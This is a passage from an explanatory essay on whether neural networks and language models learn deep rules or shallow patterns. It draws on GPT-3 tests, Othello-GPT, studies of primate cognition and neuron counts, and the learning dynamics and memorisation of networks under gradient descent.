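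Such a network fails when a carry has to travel further. The correct answer to 4,444,444,445 + 5,555,555,555 is 10,000,000,000, because the carry from the last column passes through all the others. The three-column network would answer 9,999,999,000. It would still score 96% on random sums, so an examiner who tested it that way might well conclude that it could add.

Choi's paper describes another case between a table and a general rule, an electronic circuit that can add any two numbers up to a certain length. It needs about twice as many parts to add numbers twice as long. Choi says the circuit computes sums without knowing addition. The circuit is much deeper than a table, because its size grows in proportion to the length of the numbers, while a table's size grows exponentially.

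So the counting argument rules out pure memorisation but leaves many other possibilities open. Researchers who looked inside language models have found that some do arithmetic with collections of rough heuristics, a finding they could not have reached by counting possible sums. The argument is weaker still for conversation, because nobody expects a perfect answer to every possible question, and a collection of heuristics can answer many questions well enough.

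### Early tests of GPT-3

An early user of GPT-3 asked it to sort lists of five whole numbers. With an instruction in ordinary English, it succeeded 28% of the time. Ten worked examples raised this to 50%. When the user gave no examples but wrote the request in the style of documentation for Python, a programming language, it succeeded 76% of the time.

Five different numbers have 120 possible orders, so guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. The Python version also gave no extra help with how to sort. The user concluded that GPT-3 had learned the deep pattern for sorting lists like these, but that the plain request often failed to trigger it.

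Another experienced user suspected that the model had no sorting method. Programming tutorials often print a short list before and after sorting. A model that had stored many of these examples in compressed form might sort a new list by blending the most similar ones. The Python prompt would then have worked because it resembled the tutorials.

The score of 76% on short lists fits both explanations, but they predict different results for long lists or lists of unusual things, where there are few tutorials to blend. Whatever GPT-3 was doing internally, anyone who tested it only with plain English would have badly underestimated it.

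Around the same time, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was collecting questions on which GPT models made absurd mistakes. He argued that the models had no inner picture of the world, and that more data would hide this problem without fixing it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions. The child got 73% right and GPT-3 got 63%.

Alexander argued that nobody thinks a five-year-old is missing a part of the brain that adults have. Children reason in much the same way as adults, only less well, so bad answers can't prove that something essential is missing. He suggested that brains start with shallow pattern-matching and add deeper layers as brainpower increases, with world models among the deepest. He said he was "close to 50-50" on whether this was right.

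The experiment was very small, with one child and one set of questions. The similar scores also don't show that the child and GPT-3 failed for similar reasons, and Marcus had picked his questions because GPT models did badly on them. The comparison does answer Marcus, because it shows that making silly mistakes doesn't prove the lack of a world model. But it gives little support to the idea that GPT-3 was on the same path as the child.

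Alexander made testable predictions. He gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, perhaps beating a ten-year-old on questions like Marcus's. He gave a 40% chance that the first system most people accept as AGI would need no further big change of approach.

The same argument continued over later models. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review tests of whether models can keep track of what people believe. In one test, a person finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. GPT-3.5 correctly said the person would expect chocolate, but it gave the same answer when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent.

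That looks like a shallow pattern, because the answer stayed the same after a change that matters to any human reader. But other researchers found that many of these errors disappeared when the story spelled out what the person could see through the transparent bag. Apparently the model could reason about beliefs once it had the right facts, but didn't infer that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag. As with the sorting prompts, the failure shows that the model didn't use an ability in that situation, not that it lacks the ability. It is still a weakness, since a person makes that inference without help.

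### Does a simple goal limit what a model learns?

Keller and Eisenmann argue that a simple goal can give rise to complicated means of achieving it. They are answering sceptics, who often argue that a model trained only to predict the next word can't have learned anything deeper than which words go together. Evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territory and form friendships. Keller and Eisenmann also object to treating thought as something a system has completely or not at all, since people differ in their mental abilities too.

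*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly argues that "next-token predictor" accurately describes the mechanism but is misleading as a description of the whole system. If a program carries out the model's output as an action and feeds the result back to the model, predicting the next token becomes a way of choosing what to do.

These replies rebut the claim that depth is impossible, but they don't show that any particular model has it, because a simple goal can also produce simple means. Keller and Eisenmann conclude only that it is too early to dismiss the idea that language models understand, though they cite some direct evidence for it. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they traced two steps inside the model, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model did more than match "Dallas" with "capital",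 though the chain was short and linked very well-known facts.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that training a model to minimize its next-token error also makes its long passages harder to distinguish from the training text. Any test that could tell the two apart would also reveal a way to lower the model's next-token error. Once training has made every such improvement, no test up to a given size can tell them apart, even if it looks at many tokens at once.

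So predicting one token at a time doesn't confine a model to short-range patterns. But the theorem assumes that training succeeds, as Gwern also had to. It also compares the model's text with text like the training data, so it doesn't show how the model would handle unfamiliar kinds of problems, where a deep pattern and a shallow one give different answers.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) argues that training models to predict has a flaw that no amount of data or scale can remove. The paper treats understanding as consistency between a model's probabilities in different contexts. Suppose a model gives a team a 60% chance of winning when a question is worded one way and a 60% chance of not winning when it is worded another way. If the model bet according to these probabilities, it could pay 60 cents for a bet on each outcome, with a $1 prize for the correct one. It would then spend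 $1.20 and get back $1 whatever happened. The paper proposes adding a term to the training objective that compares contexts with each other.

If this is right, scale alone won't produce a fully consistent model. But people aren't fully consistent either, and the paper gives a mathematical reason why any system with limited computing power can be consistent only to a degree. It also raises the possibility that existing models are already consistent enough that the flaw doesn't matter. The objection therefore counts more against the claim that models can reach perfect understanding than against the claim that they can reach human depth.

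*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that a model trained on text learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, which is different from learning that it is. On this account, the model finds patterns in human descriptions and has no experience to check them against. Gwern's argument assumes that modelling the writers well enough means modelling what they were writing about. The difference between the descriptions and the things described may hardly matter where many people have described something carefully. It matters more for things people rarely write down because everyone can see them, which may be why the transparent bag caused trouble. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes researchers as "deeply divided" on whether such models understand what they write.

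### Looking for depth inside the network

Arguments about the training goal can only show what a model might learn. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, review what researchers have found inside trained networks. They take understanding to mean grasping connections, and distinguish having a concept from keeping track of facts about the world and from finding a principle that connects many facts.

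Their example of a concept comes from Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found a pattern of activity that appeared when the model was given a description of the Golden Gate Bridge, in any of several languages, or a picture of it. When they set this activity to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it said that it was the bridge. So the pattern affected what the model wrote and wasn't just a by-product of certain words.

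The best example of a network keeping track of facts is Othello-GPT, a small network that Li and colleagues trained on written records of the board game Othello. Each record is a list of moves such as "E3, D3, C5". The network never saw a board or the rules, yet it learned to produce legal moves. This is difficult because a single move can flip several discs and change who owns much of the board. Li and colleagues also held back from training all games that began with one particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games, and the network still produced legal moves in them.

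They then trained a second, smaller network to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the first network's internal activity, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. When they changed a disc from black to white in the first network's internal representation of the board, it chose moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one. Like Beth, Othello-GPT had an internal map and could use it in situations it had not encountered before.

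This is good evidence that predicting the next item in a list can produce a world model. But the network got its map from a lot of practice in one small, closed world with fixed rules, so this is better evidence about depth within a domain than about breadth across domains. Even in that world, Nanda and colleagues found that the network seemed to rely on the map less in the last few moves of a game, possibly because simple shortcuts work well enough when few squares are left.

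Beckmann and Queloz expect the same mixture in large models. The clearest example of a complete principle comes from a tiny network that learned one kind of arithmetic, but researchers have also found reusable procedures in large models. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, uses one to judge when a line of text is nearly full. These procedures work alongside memorised fragments and shallow heuristics, and we can't tell from a correct answer which of them produced it.

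They also distinguish "crystallized" understanding, which training has already built into a network, from "fluid" understanding, which would let it find a new principle while working on an unfamiliar problem. A network can have a general procedure for addition that doesn't help it solve an unrelated puzzle. Most of the evidence from inside networks concerns crystallized understanding. Ngo's spectrum must also include fluid understanding if it is to end in general intelligence.

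## The view that human generality came from scale, culture and wide experience

Yudkowsky and Chollet both measure networks against people, whose reasoning they take to be deep and general. Ngo doubted that such reasoning sets people apart from other apes. He thought humans had acquired larger brains, a strong tendency to learn from one another and a great deal to learn, but no fundamentally new way of thinking. If he is right, human breadth is much like a language model's, which also comes from size and an enormous supply of human culture.

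### Chimpanzees and people

Humans can design cars and prove theorems, which no chimpanzee has done. Ngo expected Yudkowsky to use this gap to argue that a system that memorises patterns needs a sharp change in its cognitive algorithms (the basic procedures by which it learns and reasons) before it can reason reliably about something new.

Ngo considered such a change unlikely in human ancestors because human and chimpanzee brains are very similar and evolution had little time to redesign them. *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* puts the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees at around six million years ago, which is about 240,000 generations at 25 years each. Ngo proposed three smaller differences instead. Human brains are three or four times bigger. Humans also have many small adaptations of motivation and attention, such as infants' interest in speech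 and urge to imitate. And they grow up in a rich culture, which includes deliberate teaching, as the AI researcher Beth Barnes added in a comment.

On this account, chimpanzees are fairly intelligent in general, but their intelligence is not directed towards the skills people find valuable. Natural selection did not favour an aptitude for those skills, because no young chimpanzee grew up among accumulated techniques that it could have learned. Ngo thought culture had stayed so limited before humans because it accumulates only when each generation copies the last accurately.

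A simple calculation shows how much accuracy could matter. Suppose a group invents one useful technique per generation, and each technique it already has survives into the next generation with probability p. The stock grows until losses balance the one new invention:

number of techniques = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

If half the techniques survive each time they are passed on, the group never has more than about two. If 90% survive, it has ten, and if 99% survive, it has a hundred. Children who imitate a little more carefully could therefore grow up in a far richer culture without reasoning any better.

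The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that other small improvements can also have outsized effects. Someone who makes a mistake in 1% of reasoning steps will get through a chain of 100 steps correctly about 37% of the time. With mistakes in 0.1% of steps, the figure is 90%. This supports Ngo's view that a large gap in results can arise without a new algorithm. But AI systems could also get a sudden gain by making fewer mistakes. That weakens Ngo's conclusion that, because AI systems learn from human culture from the start, they will not get a sudden gain like the one humans got when culture began to accumulate.

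Ngo also thought that chimpanzees with a human inclination to learn and cooperate, raised in a culture as rich as ours, could do many manual jobs and perhaps operate machinery. The nearest real cases are chimpanzees raised by people, such as Washoe, who learned signs from American Sign Language. Ngo found these results moderately impressive but very uncertain, because researchers had tried this only a handful of times and were probably biased towards positive findings. He also thought the usual comparison between chimpanzees and humans was unfair to chimpanzees, since the humans have had a human upbringing. Feral children would be a better comparison, although abuse or earlier disabilities may explain many of their difficulties.

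Ngo then imagined a species with the general intelligence of chimpanzees, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to surviving in the wild. He claimed it would be superhuman at science, even in new areas. He admitted that the thought experiment was strange, and it also depends on separating general intelligence from adaptation to a domain. Anyone who equates generality with learning ability could reply that a species able to make discoveries in any new science is by definition more general than a chimpanzee.

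Ngo's last case was an AI trained only to answer questions. He expected it to find acting in the world about as hard as chimpanzees find science. Barnes disagreed, because predicting the world seems much closer to influencing it than living among chimpanzees is to doing science. Companies have since trained chatbots to operate computers as agents, but Ngo's case rules out such training.

### The missing car-design cortex

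In his first conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky countered that people can design cars even though no region of the brain is specialised for designing them in the way the visual cortex is specialised for seeing. A brain made up only of adaptations to particular ancestral tasks could hardly do this.

The example is evidence against that kind of brain, but it is much weaker evidence against Ngo's view, since he also believes that people have a general ability to learn. *Homo sapiens* existed for around 300,000 years before anyone built a car, and the engineers who did so could learn from existing carriages, engines and metalworking. The lack of a car-design cortex shows that people have a general ability to learn, but it doesn't show when that ability appeared or how much culture contributed.

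Ngo also warned of a bias in the other direction, which is that people tend to lump different abilities together when they do not know the mechanisms behind them. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who did not know about the visual and auditory cortex, or about eyes and ears, would be too ready to assume that any mind can both see and hear.

Ngo and Yudkowsky later turned out to be closer on chimpanzees than Ngo had supposed. In a discussion between Shulman and Yudkowsky, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, noted that Yudkowsky placed a giant innovation somewhere between the dinosaurs and some primate or bird, rather than between chimpanzees and humans. He thought it had allowed those lines to scale better. Ngo's argument from lack of time does not count against this position. But the position implies that humans are a larger version of a design that other animals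 share, which is most of what Ngo was arguing for. Cotra asked why the matching innovation in AI could not have happened already, with the invention of neural networks or of backpropagation, the method that calculates the slopes for gradient descent. In that case, little more than scaling might remain.

### Counting neurons

If the human brain is a scaled-up version of a common design, its cells should reflect that, although for a long time nobody could check. Textbooks gave the human brain 100 billion neurons, but Herculano-Houzel (2009) recounts in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that none of the senior neuroscientists she asked could name an original source for the number. She and a colleague had by then developed a way to count. She described it in *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014), an interview with MIRI, Yudkowsky's own institute. Researchers break preserved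 brain tissue down into a liquid in which cell nuclei float freely, then count the nuclei in small samples to calculate the total.

Her team found that brains of different orders of mammals follow different rules. With N for the number of neurons, the rules for brain mass are roughly:

rodents: mass ∝ N^1.55

primates: mass ∝ N^1.06

A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as heavy, because the neurons also get larger. In primates the neurons stay about the same size, so the brain is only 11 times as heavy. A capuchin monkey has 3.7 billion neurons in a 52-gram brain, while a capybara, a giant rodent, has 1.6 billion in 75 grams. Herculano-Houzel used these two rules to predict how many neurons a human-sized brain should contain, and compared the predictions with a count of neurons in human brains.

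| | Rodent rule, 1.5 kg | Primate rule, 1.5 kg | Human brain, as counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 12 billion neurons | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Cerebral cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Cerebellum | 10 billion | 61 billion | 69 billion |

The human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in any primate brain of its size. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that people usually credit with human intelligence, has about a third fewer neurons than expected. It makes up 82% of the brain's mass but holds only 19% of its neurons, a share similar to that in other mammals.

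In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel estimates that chimpanzees have about 28 billion neurons and gorillas 33 billion, so people have around three times as many as either. She suggests that other apes could not get enough energy to support more. A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so the 60 billion that human ancestors added needed another 360, which would be hard to get from an ape's raw diet. Cooking may have made up the difference. She also estimates that *Homo erectus* had 62 billion neurons, about midway between apes and modern people, but she got that figure by applying the primate rule to skull sizes, so it isn't evidence for the rule.

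Her theory that the number of neurons explains human abilities soon faced contrary evidence. The 2013 chapter predicted that humans would have more neurons than any other animal. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) then reported 257 billion in an African elephant, three times the human number and about eleven times what the rodent rule had predicted. However, 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, perhaps because of specialised control of movement and sensation. That leaves about 6 billion for the rest of the brain, far fewer than in the human cortex alone. Counting only cortical neurons would save the theory. This is a sensible choice, but it is easier to make after seeing the elephant's total.

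The human neuron count is also uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the evidence supports only a range of 61 to 99 billion. Anywhere in that range, the human brain would still resemble a large primate brain much more than a large rodent brain, but the count's near-perfect match with the prediction could be luck.

Counts over large regions might also miss a change in one important part. The prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's, according to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*. But when Gabi and colleagues counted neurons instead of measuring size, they found no relative expansion of the prefrontal region, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016). *The prefrontal cortex* describes a continuum of functions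 from monkeys to people and a "spectacular" development at the very front of the human brain, which it links to more abstract thought.

Neuron counts make it harder to claim that the human brain is exceptional, but they cannot rule out a new algorithm, since two brains with the same number of neurons could be wired differently. Herculano-Houzel expects the benefits of more neurons to grow much faster than their number, and she allows for a threshold. A larger brain of the old design could therefore produce the kind of jump that Ruthenis attributes to general intelligence.

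Shulman leaned towards an explanation based on size, experience and motivation, but did not find it fully satisfying. Among people, brain volume correlates with measures of cognitive ability at only about 0.3 to 0.4, which corresponds to 9% to 16% of the variation. Herculano-Houzel warns that rules that hold between species may not hold within one, so this low correlation is weak evidence against scale.

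### Toddlers, apes and monkeys on the same tests

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)*, which uses a version of these tests, lists the skills tested. The physical tasks cover remembering where something is, tracking a moving object, choosing the larger of two quantities and using tools. The social tasks include understanding a pointing finger and following someone's gaze.

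The chimpanzees, whose average age was ten, did about as well as the children on the physical tasks, but the children did far better on the social ones. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Herrmann's team concluded that the results did not support the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence. If humans did, the children should have done better on both kinds of task.

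This is good evidence for Ngo's second difference, the adaptations for learning from others. A child of two and a half already has a much bigger brain than an adult chimpanzee, yet the children did no better with hidden objects and tools. But the comparison is between toddlers and nearly grown apes, and a human ten-year-old would do far better than either. The chimpanzees also had to read the gestures of another species. Chimpanzees have done better in later experiments. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes some that looked towards the place where a person wrongly believed an object was, although the chimpanzees knew it was gone.

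Some results from the battery also count against the view that brain size is decisive. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and found them largely comparable to apes, which have much larger brains. Ravens, whose brains are far smaller than those of any of these primates, have done about as well as great apes on a similar set of tests. Densely packed neurons may partly make up for their small brains, since Shulman notes that birds, like primates, have unusually dense neurons.

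Perhaps neuron count matters less than Herculano-Houzel thinks, but the tests may also be too easy to show what extra neurons do. They mostly measure how well an animal can already solve simple problems, which is closer to coverage than to learning ability. A set of tests on which macaques match chimpanzees is unlikely to show what lets people learn engineering.

Orangutans provide a more direct test of whether learning from others makes a species better at solving problems alone. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean orangutans. Forss, Willems and colleagues compared the two species in zoos, where their living conditions were alike, and found that the Sumatrans solved problems better (*Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, 2016). The result fits the cultural intelligence hypothesis that a species with more chances to learn from others evolves better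 learning in general. But this is only one comparison between two species, which may differ in other ways too.

If the hypothesis is right, Ngo's three differences are linked. More culture makes learning ability more useful, and better learners can support more culture. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* presents this as one of two main explanations for why human brains roughly tripled in size so quickly, the other being competition to outwit members of one's own group. Ngo's explanation may not even need his small adaptations. *What made us “hunter-gatherers of words”* supports the suggestion that differences in social life could account for differences in culture without any special biological adaptations for passing it on.

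Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi give the brain a larger role. In 2024 they proposed that human intelligence arose from a general increase in how much information people can take in and process, without requiring a new special-purpose ability. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* applies this idea to sequences of marks left by hunter-gatherers in Central Europe. The sequences could carry roughly as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, the forerunner of Mesopotamian writing, though less than its later stages.

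Protocuneiform is only about 5,500 years old. If the comparison is sound, people had the mental capacity for such a system tens of thousands of years before they developed writing. They probably lacked the social conditions for it: larger settlements, more trade and a need to keep records. The marks cannot show that information capacity is what separates humans from chimpanzees, because everyone who made them was human.

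### General intelligence or a box of tools

Ngo's explanation works only if chimpanzees have some general intelligence that culture can build on. For many years, evolutionary psychologists mostly thought instead that the mind was a set of modules, each specialised for a purpose. Some animal abilities do look specialised in this way. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds* gives the examples of birdsong, spatial memory and imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick becomes attached to its parent.

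Psychologists look for general intelligence in the pattern of test scores. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a single number for each person, the *g* factor, accounts for a good part of the variation in scores. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* reports that this share is typically more than 30%. If an animal's abilities came from separate modules, an individual could be good at one task and bad at the next, and no such factor would appear.

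Results within species are mixed. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues gave a broad set of tasks to cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey, and argued that the monkeys have a general factor too (*General Intelligence in Another Primate*, 2009). But Herrmann and colleagues later tested chimpanzees in 15 physical and social areas and found that one factor was not enough to explain the scores (*A Modular Mind?*). Judith Burkart and colleagues reviewed the field in 2017 and favoured the view that rodents and primates have some general intelligence alongside more specialised abilities.

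Comparisons between species also support this view. Species that often innovate also tend to use tools and learn from one another, so being good at one of these does not seem to make a species worse at the others. Evolution gives us a reason to expect this. Natural selection can produce a module for storing food if the birds that store it badly die every winter, but it cannot produce one for innovation in the same way, because each new problem differs from the last.

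These correlations are hard to interpret, however. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* describes endless discussions over whether they reflect general intelligence or something else. A healthy animal that is relaxed around people may do well on every task for that reason alone. A more basic problem is that *g* measures differences between individuals. If every chimpanzee had the same general ability, their scores would show no *g* factor, however general that ability was. So the evidence makes it plausible that generality began long before humans, as Ngo's argument requires, but it is weak evidence of how much generality chimpanzees have.

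### Brains as curve-fitters

Chollet objects that a deep learning network only fits a smooth curve through its examples. The neuroscientists Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, accept much the same description of networks and apply it to brains.

They begin with the usual scientific ideal. Suppose a few measurements happen to follow a parabola:

y = a + bx + cx²

A scientist who finds this equation needs only three numbers and can extrapolate, predicting y for values of x far beyond the measurements. A network fitted to the same few measurements may be useless at those values, as in Chollet's example of a network that learned to square numbers only between 1 and 10.

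If a network is trained on dense measurements that cover nearly every value anyone will ever meet, it can answer almost every question by interpolating between nearby examples, and its failures elsewhere matter much less. Hasson and colleagues call this direct fit. They argue that evolution also works this way, since it adapts animals to their surroundings without any understanding of the rules behind them, and that brains probably do too. Each cubic millimetre of cortex has about 50,000 neurons with some 6,000 adjustable connections each, and the resulting 300 million connections are plenty for fitting a very complicated curve. In comments to Medical Xpress (2020), Hasson and Nastase said that "mindless fitting of big data to big models" was likely to give the brain the biases it needs.

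Hasson and colleagues' main example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network with 140 million parameters. Its developers trained it on 200 million pictures of 8 million people, and it could then recognise people who were not in the training set, with 95% to 99% accuracy on common tests. According to Hasson and colleagues, it would do worse on East Asian faces if its training set left them out. People show the same weakness with faces from groups they rarely see. People also aren't experts on faces in general, since they know only about 5,000. The researchers predict that a network trained on a few million pictures of 5,000 people would perform much more like a human.

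That experiment would be a useful test, but the paper only predicts its result. Some support comes from *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, which compares how chicks and networks learn to recognise objects and concludes that direct fit is a workable way to learn to see. How much structure a chick or a baby has at birth is a separate question, and recognising faces or objects doesn't require the kind of reasoning that Yudkowsky had in mind. Hasson and colleagues acknowledge that the models of the time fell short on some high-level tasks, and note that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned only from preceding words, without the sights, actions and social cues that people have.

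The moon landing is harder for direct fit to explain, because nobody had practised it. Part of the explanation is that the engineers already had relevant experience. Wernher von Braun, who led the development of the Saturn V moon rocket, had built missiles for Nazi Germany, and many rockets had exploded between then and the landing. No single mind could have reached the moon from first principles, without a large organisation and its decades of experience.

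Even so, the engineers calculated a path that nobody had flown, using laws of motion Newton worked out from falling bodies and the orbits of planets. That is the kind of extrapolation the parabola allows. Culture explains how an ordinary engineer learns those laws from a textbook, but somebody had to discover them first. Direct fit may therefore describe most of what most people do, but not the rare discoveries that culture preserves and spreads. Yudkowsky cares most about those discoveries because he expects shallow systems to fail at them.

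### Is human intelligence specialised?

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, goes further than Ngo. He said in a December 2025 podcast interview that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He also co-wrote the 2026 paper in which Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people are specialised and cannot see their own blind spots.

The brain could learn only a vanishingly small share of the possible ways to sort even very simple pictures. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible pictures made of 100 squares that are each black or white, so there are about 2^(10^30) ways to sort them into two groups. Hasson and colleagues say the brain has more than 100 trillion adjustable connections. If these could store 10^15 bits in total, the brain could have at most 2^(10^15) different settings, and so could learn at most that many ways to sort the pictures.

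But almost all of those tasks follow no rule, and nobody would want to do them. Any computer we could build would also fail at nearly all of them. The count proves that people are not universal learners, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky overestimates how general people are or underestimates how general networks are.

Hassabis made his comparison of the brain with a computer in a public reply to LeCun, whom he accused of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis said that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, and that a system can be general without being able to do everything. He added that it was remarkable that people had invented chess at all. LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and that he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level".

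They are probably right that the disagreement on that point comes from the word. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes two ways of judging human intelligence, by comparison with other animals or on an absolute scale that runs up to whatever is physically possible. People look extremely capable by the first standard and may look quite limited by the second. LeCun can accept the first judgement, and Hassabis the second, without changing his mind about any facts.

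Ngo and Yudkowsky expect different things to happen, so their disagreement doesn't depend on how they define "general". If human generality comes mostly from culture and wide experience, people should lose much of their advantage over networks on problems that nothing they have learned prepares them for. They should also be slow and clumsy at such problems and need many attempts. If generality comes instead from deep patterns that networks lack, people's advantage should be largest on those problems.

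## What gradient descent learns first and what it learns later

Yudkowsky was partly making a claim about gradient descent when he described GPT-3 as an interaction between memorised shallow patterns. Each training step follows the slope of the error, so a network tends to learn first whatever lowers the error most. That may be a surface regularity, but it may also be a rule that applies to much of the data.

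### Why strong patterns come first

Suppose a network has to list a thing's properties from its name. Many properties depend on whether the thing is an animal or a plant, since animals move and have skin while plants have roots. Only a few depend on whether it is a canary or a robin. The difference between animals and plants is therefore a much stronger pattern in the data than the difference between canaries and robins.

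Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, calculated how long a simplified network takes to learn each kind. It has an input layer, a hidden layer and an output layer, and it is linear, which means that each layer only multiplies and adds. They separated the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent patterns and gave each one a strength, s. To represent a pattern, the network needs a connection of size a into the hidden layer and another of size b out of it. It has fully learned the pattern when a × b equals s. Gradient descent changes the two connections at these rates:

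rate of change of a = b × (s − ab)

rate of change of b = a × (s − ab)

Both connections start near zero. Each one's growth depends on the size of the other, so almost nothing happens at first. Then they grow together like money earning compound interest, at a rate set by s, until ab comes close to s. If a and b start out equal, the time their product takes to rise from u₀ to u is

t = (1 ÷ 2s) × ln[u(s − u₀) ÷ u₀(s − u)]

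One unit of time is 1 divided by the step size. With a step size of 0.001, that is 1,000 passes through the training data. The logarithm changes slowly, so the time is roughly proportional to 1/s. For two patterns with strengths 4 and 1, both starting from 0.001, the formula gives:

| | Pattern of strength 4 | Pattern of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half learned | 1,037 passes | 3,453 passes |
| 99% learned | 1,611 passes | 5,751 passes |

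When the network has learned 99% of the strong pattern, it has learned only 2.4% of the weak one. Someone who stopped training at that point would have a network that could distinguish animals from plants but not canaries from robins, and might wrongly conclude that the network's design caused the failure.

A network with a small hidden layer never learns the weaker patterns. If it has room for only ten patterns, it ends up with the ten strongest, however long it trains. According to *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), earlier research found that adding layers also biases a linear network towards solutions built from few patterns.

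Linear networks can't represent most of the functions that make deep learning useful, so Saxe and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network on 32 items related like the members of a family tree. It learned the patterns in much the same way as the linear networks, though the researchers warned that this similarity probably depends on the task.

The same mathematics reproduces some of children's mental development. The 2023 review *Neural networks* describes how linear networks learn broad categories before narrow ones and make temporary errors along the way. Similarly, a child who has learned that animals have bones may believe for a while that worms have them too.

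In this example the network learns the most abstract distinction first, because it affects the most properties. The strength of a pattern does not determine whether it is deep or superficial.

### From simple statistics to complex ones

Ordinary networks also start simple. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) found that a network begins as essentially a linear classifier, which adds up separate pieces of evidence, and becomes more complex during training. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is the usual form of gradient descent and uses a small batch of examples at a time.) The paper left open why this happens and how best to measure complexity.

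*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) made the idea more precise by using artificial copies of a collection of photographs. In one copy, the images in each class matched the real photographs in the average value of every pixel and the correlations between pairs of pixels, but were otherwise random. To a person, they look like coloured fog. Yet early in training, networks trained only on these images did about as well on the real photographs as networks trained on the photographs themselves. They fell behind later, when the networks trained on photographs began to use relations among three or more pixels, which carry much of the information about edges and shapes.

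In 2024 Nora Belrose and colleagues trained networks on real images and tested them on artificial ones that matched only the simple statistics of the real images. The networks did well on the artificial images early in training, then got worse.

Belrose and colleagues found a similar order in language models, where the counterpart of a simple pixel statistic is how often each token or pair of tokens appears. They used Pythia, a family of models whose developers had released copies saved throughout training. The models first became good at predicting artificial text generated from these frequencies alone. Later they got worse at it, as their predictions came to depend on structure that the artificial text lacked. This supports the early rows of Gwern's table, where frequencies come before meaning.

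A network may also never learn the complex pattern. In 2020 Harshay Shah and colleagues built pictures from two parts, a handwritten digit and a photograph of a vehicle. Every picture in the first class had a zero and a car, and every picture in the second had a one and a truck, so either part was enough to identify the class. After training, the researchers shuffled the digits among the pictures, and the networks' accuracy fell to about chance. When they shuffled the vehicles instead, accuracy barely changed, so the networks had learned almost nothing about cars and trucks.

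In other experiments, the networks still preferred the simple feature when it was less reliable than the complex one, which made them less accurate even on new examples of the same kind. Combining several separately trained networks did not reliably help.

One reason is that the push from gradient descent shrinks as the error does. With the usual loss function for classifiers, the push on a network's score for the right answer is 1 minus the probability it gives that answer. At a probability of 0.5 the push is 0.5, and at 0.999 it is 0.001, or 500 times smaller. Once the digit has brought the probability close to 1, the network has hardly any error left to learn about vehicles from.

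Predicting text is different, because no simple feature predicts nearly every word. Some error always remains, so gradient descent keeps pushing the model to learn more patterns, which Gwern's argument depends on. But it pushes the model towards a deep pattern only where shallow ones leave errors that the deep pattern would fix.

### What networks memorise

Modern networks can memorise labels that have no relation to the images they are attached to. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues took 50,000 small photographs in ten categories and gave each one a random label, so one frog might be labelled a lorry and the next a ship. A standard image network learned every label. It then did no better than chance on new photographs, because the random labels contained no pattern that could apply to them. With the true labels, the same network got well over 80% of new photographs right.

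The labels contain about 166,000 bits of information, and the network had about 1.6 million parameters, more than enough to memorise them. The experiment shows that we can't tell whether a network has memorised its whole training set just from knowing that it could. Researchers had often explained a network's good performance on new cases by saying it was too small to memorise the old ones, but that explanation failed here.

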